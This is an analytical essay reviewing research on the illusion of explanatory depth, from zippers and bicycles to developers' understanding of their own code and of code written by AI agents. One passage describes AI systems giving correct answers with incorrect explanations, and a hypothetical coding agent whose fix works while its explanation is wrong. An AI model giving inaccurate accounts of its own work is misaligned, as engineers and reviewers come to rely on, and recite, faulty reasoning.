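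Zemla and Corral seem to have found the reverse, since photographs that exposed a device's parts lowered people's ratings of their understanding. The two results come from different comparisons. The 2002 correlation compares different devices, such as a bicycle and a television. Rozenblit and Keil themselves reported that devices with most of their parts visible also tend to have fewer parts, so people may give them high ratings because they really are easier to understand. Zemla and Corral compared ratings of the same device with and without its parts exposed, which keeps its complexity constant, so their result is better evidence about the effect of exposing parts. The correlation also concerns how high the ratings were, and a high rating for a simple device may be accurate.

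Still, the photographs don't quite rule out the idea. Seeing parts might raise confidence when they are familiar, as a bicycle chain is to cyclists, and lower it when they are strange, as the inside of a stapler is to most people. People remember less of what they see every day than one might think. Zemla and Corral cite a 2006 study by Lawson in which most people, including many experts, could not correctly draw or identify the positions of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame. In another study they cite, fewer than half of participants could pick out the real US penny from fifteen drawings.

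These studies show that people are ignorant of familiar objects, but an illusion of understanding also requires unearned confidence. In one experiment, people who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one safely themselves, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". Watching someone work the controls differs from seeing the parts of a machine, however. The missing experiment would show people the same device with familiar and unfamiliar parts exposed.

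Code is an interesting test because an engineer can see every line of a change. If people mistake seeing for understanding, she should rate her understanding higher with the file open than after closing it. If the photographs are the better guide, she should rate it lower after opening the file for the first time than after only watching the program run. Both predictions could be right, because her confidence could fall when she first opens the file and then slowly rise again over weeks of scrolling past it, without her learning anything new.

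Reviewers also can't see everything that matters. The lines on the screen divide the summed results by four, but they don't show how a library adds the results or how much memory the program uses as it runs. Meyers and colleagues mention that people may attend to a device's visible parts and neglect the hidden ones. If so, reviewers should overrate their understanding most when a short, readable change depends heavily on code elsewhere.

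### Knowledge that belongs to someone else

People also rate their understanding more highly when somebody else has the knowledge. Zemla and Corral summarise two lines of research on this. Sloman and Rabb (2016) found that people believed they understood a phenomenon better when they had heard that scientists understood it. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found that people believed they understood things better when they had access to information, for example on the internet. Gaviria and Corredor cite a 2020 finding that people were more likely to overestimate their knowledge of a topic if they thought others in their community understood it well.

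People may rate their own understanding of something more highly when they know that scientists understand it because they lose track of where their own knowledge ends. A more charitable reading is that they infer from the scientists' understanding that people can understand it, and that a layperson perhaps knows a bit of it too. On either reading, they raise their ratings without having learned anything about the mechanism.

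Easy access to information cannot by itself explain why the illusion is larger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. People can look up the capital of Peru on a phone as easily as they can look up how a zipper works, yet they overrate their knowledge of capitals less than their knowledge of zippers. This may be because they can more easily test whether they remember a capital, and so soon find out that they need the phone. If so, the difficulty of checking one's own knowledge explains much of the difference.

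People may also judge their understanding partly by what they think they ought to know. In earlier studies, Gaviria and Corredor found that the illusion was larger for historical topics that people considered it socially desirable to understand. Their 2024 experiment did not reproduce this result. This may be because its topics differed less in desirability than those in the earlier studies, but for now the effect is doubtful.

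AI systems provide knowledge and also write explanations on request. Shiffrin and colleagues expect them to make illusions of understanding worse as access becomes easier, particularly if people mistake shallow explanations for deep ones. This is a forecast, and the evidence so far is about what happens when people read AI-written explanations.

In 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, Chromik and colleagues studied explainable AI, meaning systems that come with some account of how they reach their decisions. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), users who had seen the explanations felt they understood the system but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases. The test was demanding because predicting a new case requires more than remembering the explanation.

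In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) studied explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a current language model. Their 128 participants looked at the kind of chart data scientists use to show which inputs influenced a model's decision. These charts are notoriously hard to read. One common type uses position and colour to show the importance, direction and size of each input's influence across a whole dataset. Each participant saw charts both with and without a written explanation.

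With the explanations, participants rated their understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale, and their trust in the system 0.26 points higher. Ratings of understanding rose in all seven scenarios, and rose most among people with the least experience of such charts.

The experiment did not measure whether anyone understood the charts better. The explanations may well have been good, and beginners may have gained the most because they had the most to learn. But beginners may also have been the least able to tell a good explanation from one that merely read smoothly. Either process would produce the 0.35-point increase in felt understanding. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to ask participants questions they could answer only by reading the chart correctly, as Chromik and colleagues did when they asked for predictions.

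An explanation can be wrong even when the answer is right. Truss and colleagues cite research in which an AI system gave correct advice with incorrect explanations. Users learned the faulty reasoning and kept it after they stopped using the system. A coding agent could mislead the engineer in the same way if it fixed the memory problem correctly but explained the fix incorrectly. The tests would pass, and she would be left with a wrong explanation that she could recite.

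*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* adds a detail about who is most at risk.

In this 2026 paper, participants said whether they knew the answer to a problem immediately, might solve it given more time, or could not solve it. Those who thought they might solve it given more time seemed the most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short note on its origin. They did best, and were fooled least, when the explanation gave points both for and against the answer. People who could not solve the problem did much better with most kinds of explanation than with the bare solution. The experiment measured trust in answers, not a feeling of understanding, but reviewers often have the same partial knowledge as the people who might have solved the problem with more time.

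If people count available knowledge as their own, the engineer should rate her understanding of the training program higher when the agent is available to explain it, even if she never asks it anything. A team could test this by telling half of its reviewers, before they rate themselves, that they will have to answer questions without the agent. Lower ratings in that half would fit the prediction, although some of those reviewers might rate themselves lower only because they expect to be tested.

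### Memory, haste and comparison

Judging one's own understanding takes effort. To find out whether she can explain how a zipper works, a person has to recall what she knows and look for gaps in it. But she usually gives a rating within seconds, so she may be going by how familiar the zipper feels instead. If so, anything that distracts her while she rates herself should make the illusion larger.

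Gaviria and Corredor tested this with their Colombian students. Before each initial rating, students in the high-load group saw an irregular pattern of four coloured boxes in a three-by-three grid, together with two nonsense syllables. They had to remember both and give their rating within four seconds. The low-load group had to remember three boxes in a straight line and had no time limit. Everyone then explained one historical event and rated their understanding of it again.

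The low-load group, under no time pressure, lowered their ratings by roughly 0.8 points. The high-load group's ratings fell by about a third of a point more, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Most of the illusion was therefore present without time pressure.

Gaviria and Corredor then found that students who remembered less on the memory tasks showed a larger drop, with correlations of −0.23 in the low-load group and −0.26 in the high-load group. They fitted a model in which load harms memory performance and poor performance enlarges the illusion. They rightly describe this analysis as exploratory, because they assigned the load at random but not how well students coped with it, and students with better memories may also be better judges of themselves for other reasons. The model also fits the data poorly by the usual standards.

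Students who found the memory tasks easy showed a smaller drop in their ratings. This counts against the suggestion that they mistook that ease for an understanding of history, which would have raised their initial ratings and made the drop larger.

Reflective thinking may matter more than spare memory. Both research groups measured it with a short test of trick questions. In one question, soup and crackers cost $4.50 together, and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers. The crackers cost 25 cents, though 50 is the answer that first comes to mind. In Gaviria and Corredor's data, the drop in rated understanding was about 0.35 points smaller for each extra correct answer out of three. Zemla and Corral found that people who did better on such questions rated their understanding lower in the photograph experiment, but found no such relation in the experiment with true-or-false statements.

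The prediction for code review is that an engineer who approves a change in the two minutes between meetings will overestimate her understanding of it more than one who has the afternoon free. Given the evidence, the difference is unlikely to be large, and having more time is unlikely to eliminate the overestimate.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected instead that people know more about mechanisms than their explanations show. Research on analogy suggests that novices tend to remember what things look like rather than how their parts relate, and that comparing two things can bring those relations out. To prompt this, they asked some students to make comparisons before explaining a zipper and an air pump. The comparisons enlarged the illusion, mainly for the zipper, and the explanations stayed shallow.

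Students made the comparisons after their initial ratings, so the comparisons cannot have inflated those ratings and must have lowered the later ones. Perhaps comparing a zipper with a row of buttons made students notice how much about the zipper they couldn't explain. That would help explain how people discover gaps in their understanding, but not why they were confident beforehand. The result is also less certain than it appears, because the combined analysis seems to treat each student's two devices as if they came from different students.

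An engineer reviewing a change could make the same sort of comparison. Suppose she rates her understanding of the change, then compares the change with the other way of saving memory, in which the program discards intermediate results and recomputes them. If the zipper result applies here, the comparison should make her rating fall further when she tries to explain the change, without improving her explanation.

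## Whether expertise protects scientists and software developers

Rozenblit and Keil think people overrate their understanding because they seldom get to check it. If so, an engineer who maintains a training program should overrate her understanding of it less than the people in the zipper experiments overrated theirs. They had no particular reason to know how zippers work, whereas she needs to know how the program works and finds out that she was wrong about it when it breaks. But expertise also makes people confident, and that confidence can extend to things they have forgotten or never learned.

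Experts can look like good judges of their own understanding simply because they know a lot. If an engineer rates her understanding of every program in her field at 6 out of 7, the rating will be about right for the programs she knows well. A researcher who asked only about those would conclude that she knows her limits. To test this, the researcher would also have to ask about programs she knows less well.

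### People who ride bicycles

In *The science of cycology*, Lawson (2006) tested what people know about bicycles. Participants rated their understanding of how bicycles work on a scale from 1 to 7. They then added the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame to a sketch, tried to pick the correct position of each from four pictures, and rated themselves again. Lawson counted only mistakes that would badly impair a real bicycle. The most common was a chain looped around both wheels, which would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

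| Participants | Number | Made at least one drawing error | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 5.4 | 5.6 |

About nine in ten experts in this study drew a bicycle that would work, so Zemla and Corral's summary, that most people and many experts fail, is too harsh on the experts. The experts' ratings of their own understanding also rose slightly after the test, whereas the illusion would have made them fall. The non-experts' ratings barely moved, perhaps because many non-experts couldn't tell that their drawings were wrong.

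In all three groups, people who rated themselves higher made fewer errors, but the correlations were modest, between 0.29 and 0.48 in size. So the cyclists knew more than other people and knew that they did, but their individual ratings didn't predict their errors noticeably better than other people's did. The test was also easy for them, because anyone who has put a chain back on knows where it goes. Lawson points out that even physicists disagree about why a moving bicycle stays upright, and a cyclist who rates her understanding at 6 might not be able to explain that either.

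Another 58 non-experts did the same tasks with a real bicycle in front of them. Only 16 per cent made a drawing error, a rate statistically no worse than the experts'. An engineer with the code open is in a similar position, since she can look up much of what she doesn't remember. Whether she should count that as understanding depends on what the rating is for, but it is enough if she will always have time to look.

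### Knowledge that has faded

Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, asked people to judge how well they could explain topics, including some related to what they had studied. Expertise made people more confident that they could explain a wide variety of phenomena, but writing full explanations then showed them that they had been too confident.

People with more education judged their own ability accurately on topics that were merely familiar, but showed the illusion on topics from their main field of study. Fisher and Keil attribute this to people not realising how much detail they had forgotten.

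Anyone who once knew a subject well could overestimate how well they understand it now. A physics graduate may forget how transistors work but still remember understanding them and passing an exam on them. She then rates her past understanding instead of her current one. People who never studied transistors have no such memory to mislead them.

If forgetting is the cause, the result applies less to engineers who work with a subject every day than to those who only studied it once, because daily work refreshes knowledge and exposes gaps. Someone who wrote a data pipeline three years ago and has not opened it since is more like the graduate than someone who fixed it last week is. Shiffrin and colleagues expect the same of scientists, whose understanding of their own published work may shrink to little more than its conclusion. They add that notes may not help much, because a short note can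 preserve the feeling of understanding better than the understanding itself.

### Scientists and the methods they use

There is much less evidence about working scientists. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, the philosopher Petri Ylikoski (2009) argued that scientists are prone to the illusion too, but he called his suggestions somewhat speculative because he had found little relevant research. He treats understanding as the ability to say what would have happened if conditions had been different, and often to predict or control the thing understood. On his account, people can feel that they understand something without having this ability.

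Part of Ylikoski's argument is that explanations in science get less scrutiny than methods and data. Journals give authors detailed instructions for presenting methods and data, but none for presenting explanations, which authors often leave vague in the discussion section. Scientists explaining a new result for the first time also have no correct explanation to compare theirs with, whereas the people in the 2002 experiments could read an expert's account of the zipper and see what they had missed.

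He also suggests that scientists may mistake understanding a theory for understanding the thing it describes. An economist who has mastered the mathematics of a model understands the model, but she could still be unable to say what would happen to an actual economy if interest rates rose. Similarly, an engineer who knows a machine-learning library thoroughly might mistake that knowledge for an understanding of a particular program that uses it.

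He also suggests that people may feel they understand a hypothesis because they are confident that it is true. An engineer whose tests all pass has good reason to think that a change works. She might then feel that she also knows why it works, even though the tests don't show why.

These are reasons to look for the illusion in science, but they do not establish how common it is. Reviewers, rivals and students also question scientists, whereas few people are ever asked how a zipper works. Ylikoski leaves open whether some of the causes he lists might make scientists underrate their understanding.

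Shiffrin and colleagues make their case with linear regression, which fits a straight line to data to predict one quantity from another. Most scientists use it, and Shiffrin and colleagues say that, in their experience, even researchers with sophisticated statistical training overestimate how well they understand it. One of their examples is a puzzle that the statistician Frederic Lord published in 1967.

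In the puzzle, a school weighs its pupils at the start and the end of the year. Individual pupils gain or lose weight, but the average weights of the boys and of the girls stay the same. One statistician concludes that nothing has affected either group. Another compares boys and girls who started at the same weight, finds that the boys ended up heavier, and concludes that boys gained more.

Both have calculated correctly. Suppose that boys average 60 kilograms and girls 50, and that pupils on average end the year half as far from their own group's average as they started. A boy and a girl both start at 55. He is light for a boy, so his expected final weight is 57.5, while she is heavy for a girl, so hers is 52.5. This gap of 5 kilograms appears even though neither group has changed, because comparing a boy and a girl of the same starting weight here means comparing a light boy with a heavy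 girl.

Lord considered the second conclusion absurd and said so in another note two years later, but respected statisticians have defended it ever since. Shiffrin and colleagues side with Lord. They point out that the same method gives the opposite answer if one starts from the final weights and works backwards. Some defenders reply that the causal question was ambiguous from the start.

The dispute shows that people can be expert at a calculation and still disagree about what its result means. Newton's dice problem, in which he got the right answer for a faulty reason, shows a similar gap between calculating and explaining. But neither case measures the illusion, because nobody compared how well these experts thought they understood the problem with how well they actually understood it. Lord's critics may know exactly where the difficulty lies and disagree with him about it.

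Individual mistakes are weak evidence of a gap in understanding. To illustrate chaos, Shiffrin and colleagues describe starting with a fraction *x*, replacing it by 3 × (1 − *x*) and repeating, and say that nobody can predict the result many steps ahead. But each step multiplies the distance from 0.75 by −3, so a short formula gives the result after any number of steps. Perhaps they meant 3*x*(1 − *x*), but that rule isn't chaotic either, because it settles slowly towards two thirds. A reader can't tell from the page whether this mistake, or Newton's, reflects a gap in understanding or only a careless moment.

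Some experts know their limits. According to Shiffrin and colleagues, scientists who build mathematical models of aircraft wings admit they cannot fully explain why the models work, and manufacturers test their designs in wind tunnels instead of relying on the equations alone. Shiffrin and colleagues suspect that scientists are more likely to recognise gaps in their understanding when a subject is obviously complicated than when it looks simple, as regression does. If they are right, the engineer should be more careful about the line that divides the summed results by four than about the obviously difficult parts of the program.

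AI could widen the gap between using a method and understanding it. In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued that AI tools can produce illusions of understanding in scientific research. Drawing on their argument, Shiffrin and colleagues say that people mistake an algorithm's ability to predict for an understanding of what it predicts, and that people trust authorities who use such algorithms successfully. A biologist whose model reliably predicts which compounds will kill a bacterium might feel that she knows how they kill it.

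One could reply that scientists can trust a tool without overrating their own understanding. Shiffrin and colleagues accept that modern science could not proceed if scientists had to master every algorithm they use, and the biologist may know that she can predict what the compounds do but can't explain it. The original argument predicts that scientists who use such tools will rate their understanding of the phenomenon higher without doing better on questions about it. Evidence that scientists rely on AI is not enough to confirm this prediction.

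### Developers questioned about systems they wrote

Software offers a better test because researchers can compare a developer's answers with the code. For *What Developers (Care to) Recall* (2020), Krüger and Hebig interviewed 17 experienced developers, each about a system they had worked on. Eleven of the systems had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and eight had only one active developer.

Each interview lasted between 1 and 2.5 hours. The developer first rated, from 0 to 100 per cent, how well they still knew the system as a whole, and separately rated their knowledge of its architecture, its code and one particular file. They then answered three blocks of questions from memory and repeated the ratings after each block. Krüger and Hebig chose the files and did not let the developers look at the system until the end.

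In the first block, on architecture, developers drew a diagram of the system, named its main controlling file and said what else a given file relied on. The second covered the system's history, such as who owned a file, how large it was and when somebody last changed it. In the third, developers explained what three files were for and what data those files modified, then gave details of individual methods (the named routines within a file), such as the inputs each one needs.

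On average, the developers scored 80 per cent. They did best on architecture and on what files were for. Details of methods were harder, with average scores between 55 and 75 per cent, and fewer than half of the developers knew how large a file was or when it had last changed. Scores on the code questions were not clearly related to how long ago the developer had last edited the file, so they do not support the idea that forgetting is the main problem, at least for systems like these.

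By the end of the interview, eight developers had lowered their overall rating, eight had left it unchanged and one had raised it by 5 points. Krüger and Hebig report an average fall of 13.75 points. This is probably the average for the eight who lowered their ratings, since eight falls totalling 110 points would average 13.75, whereas 17 whole-number changes cannot average that figure. If so, the average fall across all 17 developers was about 6 points.

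At the start, about as many developers rated themselves above their eventual score as below it. By the end, most rated themselves below it. The first ratings therefore seem to have been closer to the scores, and answering the questions made the developers, on average, underrate themselves. Some said the questions had revealed gaps in their knowledge. They may well have noticed real gaps but given them too much weight, since they had answered four fifths of the questions correctly.

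In the standard experiment, which compares ratings only with other ratings, the same fall would have counted as evidence of an illusion.

The comparison has weaknesses, though. The ratings were not predictions of a test score, and more questions about file sizes would have lowered the scores and made the same first ratings look inflated. Krüger and Hebig make a similar point. They also had to mark the answers with the developers, partly because companies would not let outsiders inspect the code alone. A developer who misunderstood a file's purpose might still have misunderstood it when she helped to mark her answer.

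Many of the questions also tested knowledge of facts, which people judge fairly well. Knowing who owns a file or which inputs a method takes is more like knowing a country's capital than explaining how a zipper works. Drawing the architecture and listing a file's dependencies come closer to mechanistic understanding, but nobody had to explain step by step how the system turns an input into an output. The developers might have known how much they remembered and still have overrated how well they could explain the system.

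The study is even less conclusive about whether developers who rated their understanding higher also scored higher. Kendall's tau between ratings and scores was 0.176 for the first ratings and 0.032 for the last, and neither figure differed significantly from zero. Assuming no ties, the first ratings put about 80 of the 136 possible pairs among the 17 developers in the right order and 56 in the wrong one. For the last ratings, the counts were about 70 and 66.

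Krüger and Hebig acknowledge that a sample of 17 could reliably detect only a strong correlation. The true correlation could be moderate or zero. The apparent decline between the first and last ratings could also easily be due to chance.

When asked how they chose their ratings, eight developers mentioned the system's general structure and five mentioned their work on it. Two had considered how long they would need before they could start changing the system again, which is a practical and perhaps good standard. Four had guessed. Two developers who both say "70 per cent" may therefore mean different things, which would weaken the correlation even if each knew the gaps in their understanding of their own system.

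### A number seen beforehand

If developers' ratings are partly guesses, irrelevant information should be able to change them. Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022), in *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, tested 206 students and 50 professionals for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen.

Each participant rated how hard one short piece of Java code was to understand, from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very hard), with no time limit. The code either checked whether a text contained both capital and small letters or, in the harder version, found the longest stretch of text that reads the same backwards. Beforehand, some participants read that an expert system had rated the code 3 and others read that it had rated it 8, though no such system existed. A control group saw no rating.

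| Hint | Students' average rating, easier code | Students' average rating, harder code |
|---|---|---|
| 3 out of 10 | 2.56 | 4.67 |
| None | 4.00 | 5.25 |
| 8 out of 10 | 3.25 | 6.22 |

Overall, the invented number given as a hint had a clear effect on participants' ratings, with a standardised coefficient of 0.165. The actual difficulty of the code had an effect about two and a half times as large, at 0.418.

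The anchoring effect is clearest in the harder code. With the easier code, students who had no hint gave the highest average rating, which anchoring doesn't explain. The median rating for that code was 2 whatever the hint, so a minority of high ratings must have produced the differences between the averages. Wyrich and colleagues nevertheless found no reliable difference between the two pieces of code in the strength of the hint's effect.

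They also found no difference between students and professionals, so this result provides no evidence that experience protects people from anchoring. However, the comparison is imprecise. There were few professionals, six of whom were researchers, and only two professionals saw the easier code with the hint of 8.

Wyrich and colleagues asked participants how understandable the code was but did not test whether they understood it. In an earlier experiment they describe, 43 students saw an invented score of 4 or 8 beside the code and also had to work out what the code would output. The score had a large effect on their ratings but no detectable effect on how well they understood the code. This result is more worrying for anyone who uses ratings to judge comprehension.

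A description that calls a change a small fix could similarly make the change seem easier to the engineer. If every reviewer reads the same description, their ratings may all shift together, which affects bias but not ranking accuracy. If descriptions differ between changes, reviewers could also rank the changes in the wrong order, because a difficult change with a reassuring description may seem easier than a simple one without it.

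### Developers who judge their skill fairly well

In other studies, programmers have judged themselves more accurately. In *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2022), Peitek, Bergum and colleagues measured how quickly and correctly 37 programmers, most of them students, could work out what short pieces of Java code do. Performance correlated 0.59 with the programmers' ratings of themselves against their peers, but only 0.15 with their years of programming experience.

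That correlation is strong for a single question, but it is probably somewhat too high. With 37 people, the usual approximation gives a range of about 0.3 to 0.8 for the true correlation. The result also comes from a questionnaire with 49 measures, and the strongest of many correlations tends to be partly due to chance.

A larger study found a weaker relation. Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl, in *Relations between effort estimates, skill indicators, and measured programming skill*, gave five programming tasks to 104 professional developers from companies in Poland and Ukraine. Self-rated programming skill correlated 0.29 with measured skill. When two developers rated themselves differently, the one with the higher self-rating was more skilled about 65 per cent of the time. The companies' division into junior, intermediate and senior developers predicted the more skilled developer less often,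 57 per cent of the time.

Before starting, the developers also said how sure they were that they knew how to solve each task. Each developer's average answer correlated 0.37 with skill, slightly more than the general rating did, though the difference could be due to chance.

Overconfidence depended on the kind of task. Jørgensen and colleagues asked the developers to estimate how long nine jobs would take. The least skilled quarter gave the lowest estimates for the four larger projects, 43 hours on average compared with 66 for the most skilled quarter. They gave the highest estimates for the five short tasks, 278 minutes compared with 112, although developers who solved those tasks typically needed less than 40. Nobody built the larger projects, so the low estimates for them are optimistic only in comparison with other developers' times and estimates.

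Both studies concern general skill, and a developer can know how good she is without knowing how well she understands a particular program. Peitek and colleagues also collected some evidence on the latter. Their participants had up to three minutes to read each piece of code and pressed a button when they thought they had understood it. They saw an input only afterwards, and chose the resulting output from four options. They got 74 per cent of the answers right.

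Even after this step, programmers gave the wrong answer, or none, about a quarter of the time. Some had probably misunderstood the code. Others may have run out of reading time, or understood the code but made a mistake in the mental arithmetic. Only 5 of 36 people got the answer for the Ackermann function, a short routine that calls itself so many times that tracing it by hand is laborious, while all 35 who saw a routine for recognising palindromes answered correctly. The errors therefore do not directly measure false confidence, but they show that programmers who told a researcher "I've understood this" could not always use the code correctly a minute later.

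### Which systems the evidence covers

None of these studies had engineers rate their understanding of a system they work on, explain its mechanism step by step, and then rate their understanding again. The claim that engineers share the illusion therefore rests mainly on studies of other people and on the reasonable assumption that engineers' minds work the same way. Fisher and Keil give a good reason to doubt that training alone protects anyone, but they do not show what happens to people who use their knowledge every day.

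The best available evidence is against a large illusion when developers judge their understanding of small systems they wrote or helped to write. The developers Krüger and Hebig interviewed knew a lot about their systems, and their first ratings were too low about as often as they were too high. The sample was small and the questions were mostly about facts, so the study doesn't show that such developers never overrate themselves. But a fall in their ratings after questioning isn't enough evidence that they generally do.

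Krüger and Hebig limit their conclusions to smaller systems, and only four of the 17 systems had more than 100,000 lines. In a large system, other people wrote most of the code that any one developer depends on. She may judge soundly how well she knows her own part but have a much vaguer idea of how well she knows the rest.

Authorship may matter even more than size. A developer who writes a program has to decide how each part will work, and she finds out where she was wrong when the program fails. Somebody who only reads and approves the finished code has made few of those decisions and seen few of those failures. The engineer's training program is an example, since the coding agent made the change and the tests passed. A study could test this by asking developers to rate and then explain their understanding of two modules they maintain, similar in size, one they wrote and one they only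 reviewed. If authorship keeps ratings accurate, they should overrate their understanding of the reviewed module more, even with the same employer, programming language and years of experience.

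## What developers understand of code that AI wrote for them

Developers may understand code that AI wrote for them less well than code they write themselves, and they may not notice. In five recent experiments, participants worked with AI, took a test of their understanding, and gave some judgement of their own.

### Finding faults in one's own code and in generated code

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, compared code that people wrote themselves with code they produced by prompting an AI chat. The researchers looked through a survey of 95 earlier experiments on code comprehension and found none that tested participants on their own code.

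The researchers gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java tasks. The tasks were to remove the last line break from a text, convert percentages into grades, and calculate invoices for different kinds of customer. Each participant solved one task alone and one with the AI chat, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. They didn't tell participants in advance about the comprehension test, so that nobody would study the code unusually closely.

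Once a participant's two solutions had passed the researchers' tests, the experimenter planted four faults in each, which the papers call mutations. These were small errors such as adding one to a number, turning a plus into a minus or reversing a condition. In the engineer's training program, dividing the summed results by three instead of four would be such a fault. Participants then had to find the faults by reading the code. They also searched for five faults in a ready-made solution to the third task, which they had never seen.

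| Code | Planted faults found | Wrongly marked places, as a share of all marks | Seconds per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2.4% | 32.5 |
| Made with the AI chat | 80% | 3.4% | 41.6 |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 12.7% | 87.2 |

The times come from a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and tasks. One sentence in the paper swaps two of the conditions, so people appear to have taken longer with their own code than with unseen code. Unseen code actually took about 2.7 times as long.

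By all three measures, generated code was closer to the participants' own code than to unseen code. People evidently learn something about code by prompting for it, reading it and getting it to work. The difference between own and generated code is less certain than the difference between generated and unseen code. Participants spent an estimated 22 per cent less time on their own code than on generated code, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 38 per cent.

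Oertel and colleagues call this shortfall cognitive debt, the gap between how well people understand a system and how well their work on it requires them to understand it. The debt added little time in their study. Participants needed about 25 minutes to write a program alone and 15 with the chat, and searching for faults took only half a minute longer in the generated code than in their own. But they missed one fault in five in the generated code, compared with one in nine in their own, and a missed fault can take far more than half a minute to deal with later.

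Participants did better on their own code partly because they remembered it. They said they had remembered the original line for 59 per cent of the faults they found in their own code and 34 per cent of those they found in the generated code. Someone who remembers typing a plus sign can notice that it has been changed to a minus without knowing why the plus matters. Oertel and colleagues accept this and reply that memory and comprehension both help with later work. That is reasonable, but it means the experiment doesn't show how much mechanistic understanding people lost.

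An unplanned analysis suggests that how participants used the chat affected their speed. They took longer per fault if more of their final program came straight from the AI's answers, or if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. Those who rated themselves as more proficient with AI coding tools were also slower.

### Who noticed the difference

After programming but before hearing about any faults, 33 participants rated their understanding of each solution from 1 to 5. Twelve rated their understanding of their own code higher, three rated their understanding of the AI's code higher, and 18 rated the two equally. On the later test, participants understood their own code better on average, a difference that about a third of them had reported in their ratings.

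The scale left people little room to report a difference between how well they understood their own code and the AI's. Nobody rated their own code below 4, and 24 people gave it a 5, the top of the scale. The three people who rated the AI's code higher must therefore have given it a 5 and their own a 4. According to the published totals, the AI's code received 17 fives, so the other 14 came from people who had also given their own code a 5. Those 14 were among the 18 people who reported no difference. Some of them may have felt a difference too slight to justify a 4. Asking which of the two programs they understood better would have revealed it.

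Each extra point in participants' ratings of how well they understood a program went with about 20 per cent less time per fault, although the plausible range is again wide, from 1 to 35 per cent. Participants gave these ratings before they searched for faults, so they cannot have based them on how the search went. Each extra point in their ratings of their general programming skill went with 34 per cent less time. The model included both ratings, so the rating of a particular program added information beyond the rating of skill. Years of professional experience did not predict faster work, and if anything, more experienced participants were slightly slower than others who rated their skill equally.

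These results don't show how often people correctly identified which of their two programs they understood less. The model combines differences between people with differences between programs, and Oertel and colleagues don't report whether the 18 people who saw no difference actually had none. Bias also can't be calculated from these data, because the ratings are in points and performance is measured in seconds.

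The participants agreed with each other much more in interviews after the test. All of them said that they generally understand generated code less well than code they write, and nine said that it feels more like unknown code. But by then they had searched for the faults, heard how they had done and learned what the study was about. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

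A developer can sincerely believe that AI-written code is generally harder to understand and still give a particular program a 5 because it is short and the tests pass. Three participants said they saw little or no difference for tasks as small as these but expected one for larger tasks. Another participant found the unseen code easier than the code from the chat and thought this was because a human had written it, although an AI had written both.

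Ten people also said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One of them described the attitude as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how much people checked the two kinds of code, so those who sensed that they understood the generated code less well didn't generally make up for it with more checking.

### Questions made from each person's own program

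*(Im)Paired Programming* found a larger loss. In its experiment, 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either a coding agent that edited their files directly or a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic examples of syntax. Students with the chatbot had to write the program themselves or adapt its examples. Because both groups used AI, the experiment compares having it write the program with asking it for help with syntax.

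Because the students' programs all differed, a language model wrote twelve questions for each student, using names and snippets of code from that student's program. The students answered without access to their files, seeing only the snippets included in the questions.

| What the student had to do | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Select the names that occur in the program | 70% | 79% |
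| Tell their own code from an equivalent version | 59% | 96% |
| Say what a piece of code is for | 63% | 86% |
| Predict the effect of a change to the code | 74% | 75% |

Agent users scored an average of about 67 per cent across the four kinds of question, and chatbot users scored 84. The gap was largest in recognising their own code. Agent users did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing when picking out code they had submitted minutes earlier.

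However, an engineer can understand code without recognising it. She might know exactly how her program combines four batches but be unable to say which of two equivalent loops it uses. Of the four kinds of question, predicting the effect of a change comes closest to testing mechanistic understanding, and the two groups scored almost the same on those questions. One of them concerned the page element that displays whose turn it is. If someone renames the element but leaves the code that looks for the old name, the display never updates.

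The researchers suggest that the questions about changes may have been too easy, or that agent users did understand how their website behaved. Students who knew web programming may also have worked out the answers from the code in the questions, whoever had written it. But the questions about purpose also showed the code, and agent users did much worse on those. The result could also be due to chance, because each student answered only three questions about changes, and the results are consistent with a true loss of up to 18 points. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that agent users knew less about what was in their programs and what it was for, but it doesn't establish how much less they knew about how it worked.

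The students then had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, coloured symbols for the two players and a reset button to their own programs. Everyone had only the syntax chatbot. Agent users did about as well as the others. According to the researchers' analysis, the agent users' more complete starting programs made the task easier, but their weaker understanding of those programs made it harder, and the two effects cancelled out. This explanation is plausible but rests on correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned the AI systems, not the students' levels of understanding. Students who understood more may have been better programmers to begin with.

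The students' judgements of their own understanding were consistent with their test results. On a five-point scale, chatbot users rated their agreement that they understood how their code worked at 4.2 on average, and agent users rated theirs lower. Across all 54 students, each extra point on this scale was associated with a comprehension test score about 12 percentage points higher, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.6. Students' ratings of how easily they could add features also predicted how well they added them, but less strongly.

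These correlations combine chatbot users and agent users. Chatbot users rated their understanding higher and scored higher, which would produce some correlation even if nobody could tell how they compared with others in their own group. A team in which everybody uses agents would need the correlation among agent users alone, which the published analysis doesn't give.

Although the students knew that they understood less, they still preferred the agent to the chatbot for new tasks. One student rarely reviewed the agent's changes, despite believing that this would be "detrimental in the long run".

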